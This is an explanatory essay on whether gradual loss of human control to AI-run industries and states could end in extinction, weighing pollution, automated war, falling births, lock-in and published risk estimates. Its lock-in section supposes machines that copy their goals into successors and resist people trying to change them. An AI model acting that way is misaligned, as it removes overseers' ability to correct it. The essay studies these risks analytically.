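People need clean water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, while many machines would last longer in air without oxygen because they would not rust. Today a factory's owners, workers and customers breathe the same air as its neighbors, which gives them a reason to keep it clean. An industry with no human workers or customers would have less reason to do so, though any human owners would still need breathable air.

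To cause extinction, pollution would have to become deadly everywhere, including indoors, before anyone stopped it. Oxygen loss could not do this quickly, because burning all known coal, oil and gas would use up only a few percent of the oxygen in the air. Waste heat and long-lasting poisons are more plausible dangers. People could survive in sealed buildings, much as crews already live for months in submarines, but they would depend completely on whoever supplied their power and filters.

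Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But they had cheap substitutes, and they answered to voters who could get skin cancer. Governments that no longer answered to humans might act more slowly against a global pollutant.

### War between machine-run states

States might fight over the remaining land, or go to war by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that armed forces can mistake an error for a deliberate attack, and that some kinds of automation leave less time to check. Two cautious governments with very fast systems could therefore end up in a war neither wanted.

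Wars now end partly because they depend on people. Soldiers desert, workers tire of shortages, and governments surrender to save their populations. A state whose machines did the fighting and made the weapons could continue a war past the point where these pressures would have ended it, perhaps even after the people it was defending had died. This is the main reason to think machine-run wars could be worse than earlier ones.

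The weapons would still have to reach people on remote islands and in mountain valleys, where an army has little reason to aim them. Smoke from a large nuclear war could ruin harvests over much of the world for years, but some people in the southern hemisphere would probably live through it. An engineered disease might spread further. Machines would also have a lot to lose, because chip factories and power stations are easier to destroy than scattered villages. Even states that cared nothing for people would therefore have reason to bargain. The American and Chinese presidents' statement on nuclear weapons helps only a little, because it does nothing to slow the crisis leading up to a launch.

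### Falling birth rates in comfort

The gentlest route to extinction involves no shortage or violence. Suppose life under machine rule is pleasant, AI companions are more patient than any spouse, and women have one child each on average. Each generation would then be about half the size of the one before. Eight billion people would become eight million after ten generations, or about 300 years, and a single person after 33 generations, or about a thousand years. Such a low birth rate is plausible, since South Korea's is already lower.

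Humanity would die out this way only if every group had too few children to replace itself for centuries. Some groups would probably have enough. The Amish, who number about 400,000 in North America and limit their use of technology, double their population roughly every 20 years. Their share would grow as everyone else's shrank, although some of their descendants would presumably leave for a more comfortable life. A purely voluntary decline seems more likely to leave a smaller and more traditional humanity than to end in extinction. Extinction would probably require either someone holding births down everywhere, as the humane elite does in Kaczynski's scenario, or land so expensive that nobody had room for children.

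This route also gives the most warning. People would have centuries to notice the decline and pay parents more or change how they lived, as long as they could still make those decisions.

### Why time matters

None of these routes seems likely to kill everyone in any particular year. But people under a permanent arrangement have to survive every year of it. If the yearly chance of extinction stays the same,

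chance of surviving *n* years = (1 − yearly chance of extinction)ⁿ

Suppose the chance starts at 0.1% a year in two worlds. In one it stays at 0.1%, and in the other it halves every century because each near miss leads to some improvement.

| Years | Survival if the risk stays at 0.1% a year | Survival if the risk halves each century |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 82% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 82% |

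Extinction is almost certain eventually in the first world, but in the second humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving forever, because the later risks shrink so fast that they add up to very little. During the first century, nobody could tell the two worlds apart by counting survivors.

How quickly the risk falls can matter more than how high it starts. A risk of 1% a year that halves each century leaves about a 13% chance of surviving for ever. With a steady risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival falls below that after about 2,000 years.

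The long-run claim about machine rule therefore depends on whether anyone can still correct errors. Lock-in may do no harm at first, but whatever risk remains when it begins may become permanent. People who depend on machines could be healthy, rich and fond of them, and still have no way to make a badly designed power grid or a tense border safer. This is a better argument for eventual extinction than one based on any single route, because it doesn't require us to guess which route would happen.

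This argument has a gap, though, because people need not be the ones who correct the errors. Machines that cared about human survival might find and remove dangers faster than any parliament, and a world government run by them might end war altogether. Moravec's firms and Asimov's Machines are supposed to do something like this. People have lived with thousands of nuclear weapons for decades, so they shouldn't assume they would do better. Disempowerment leads towards extinction only if whoever is in charge can't see the remaining dangers or doesn't care enough to reduce them. If that turned out to be so after the arrangement was locked in, people would have no remedy.

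Machines could also make lock-in easier. Dictators die, and their successors often want something different, but a machine could copy its goals exactly into its replacement and watch for anyone trying to change them. Merely depending on machines isn't lock-in, because a hospital that has no human planners left can train new ones. Loss of control would be permanent only if something kept preventing people from regaining it, such as machines that resisted, or rivals who would overrun any country that stopped to try.

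### What people estimate

The highest detailed estimate comes from Andrew Critch, who had earlier described the production web with Stuart Russell. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) gives humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He attributes 35 percentage points of the risk to losing control of one of the first human-level systems, and another 50 to people gradually ceding the Earth to machines afterward and dying of pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some combination. By his estimates, if humanity survived the first danger, it would still have a 77% chance (50 out of 65) of dying from the second.

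Critch's argument rests on people's attitudes as well as economics. He divides the economy into industries that build and maintain machines, such as mining, freight and construction, and industries that serve only humans, such as health care and education. He expects the first group to flourish and the second to languish because he thinks 1–10% of people will tolerate this, even if it leads to human extinction, and will gain power by doing so. After talking to hundreds of colleagues in AI, he thinks that more than 1% of developers, and perhaps 10%, already feel this way. He proposes making the industries that serve humans rich and influential enough to defend their customers, and he has co-founded a health care company himself.

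Those conversations are evidence that such people exist, but they don't show that a small minority would prevail over everyone who wanted to live. Critch's dates are also hard to accept. He puts most of the gradual risk in decisions made between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. If energy use started doubling every two years in 2030, by 2050 it would still be only about an eighth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. For his dates to hold, growth would have to be even faster, or war or pollution would have to kill everyone before land and energy ran out.

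Duvenaud's 70–80% chance of "doom" includes outcomes other than extinction. "Maybe we're not literally dead", he told Wiblin, giving the example of people forced to become poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. In an essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* wrote that complete disempowerment followed by extinction could be "more likely than not", and called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

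Larger groups give lower figures. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered this wording of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey worded the question in four ways, three of which produced a median of 5% and the other 10%.

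The most recent panel of forecasters, surveyed in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), estimated the chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. The median estimate was 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030.

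| Who | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Critch | Human extinction from AI | 85%, of which 50 points come from a gradual handover |
| Duvenaud, speaking to Wiblin | Loss of almost everything he values by 2100, whether or not people are alive | 70–80% |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | Extinction within 300 years, if hostile AIs take over | about 25% |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | Extinction or similarly severe permanent disempowerment | median 5% |
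| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid progress) |

Only Critch and Greenblatt estimate extinction alone, and they disagree sharply. Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if hostile AIs take over, but he thinks some would probably survive. If he is right, extinction should be even less likely after a peaceful handover, except in the uncoordinated race that he treats as a special case. The survey of researchers can't resolve this disagreement, because one person could answer 5% with extinction in mind and another could mean a comfortable life without influence. The panel's question, by contrast, is too narrow, because it wouldn't count permanent disempowerment that killed nobody or a slow extinction through falling births.

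The difference in definitions can be very large. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own, but they show how the parts fit together:

total existential risk = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that its damage is permanent) + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

Suppose the panel's 10% chance of a catastrophe is right, one catastrophe in ten does permanent damage, and there is also a 20% chance that people lose control for good without any disaster. The total existential risk is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2, or 21%. Two people who agreed on every fact would therefore give different answers if one was asked about disasters that end humanity's prospects (1%) and the other about existential risk (21%).

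### Reasons to distrust the numbers

Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for suitable comparisons and noted that AI more capable than people is in a real sense unprecedented. Without a track record, individual guesses vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01%, by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people define "doom" differently. An average of these estimates would depend mostly on who was asked.

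The answer certainly depends on who is asked. Before the talks at a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. Most of that gap probably comes from who decided to attend, though the organizers had also reworded the question and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in.

Answers also depend on how the question is asked. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open-ended question, what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named a threat to human existence and 1% named disempowerment, as Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Far more named misuse or misinformation. These results are compatible with the median of 5%, since a person can believe in a one-in-twenty chance of disaster and still worry more about something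 that is already happening. But they suggest that many researchers think about extinction mainly when asked about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how the AI Impacts survey framed the question.

Asking language models to estimate the risk doesn't help much. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models the AI Impacts question. The models learned from human writing, including these same surveys, so their agreement on a number is hardly independent evidence for it.

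Most people who give estimates are experts in AI, but the ways humans could go extinct involve farming, demography, public health and war. Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in the social sciences and hopes historians and economists will be annoyed enough to do better. 80,000 Hours thinks more people should work on gradual disempowerment, but it is very uncertain how likely the various forms of it are, and says some of them might look like a utopia.

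The figures show that many informed people don't consider the danger negligible. But hardly anyone has separately estimated how likely disempowerment is to lead to extinction, so the figures can't establish that it usually would. Parts of that step can be studied now. A city could find out how long its food would last if automated deliveries stopped, and a government could check how many of its emergency systems rely on the same AI model.
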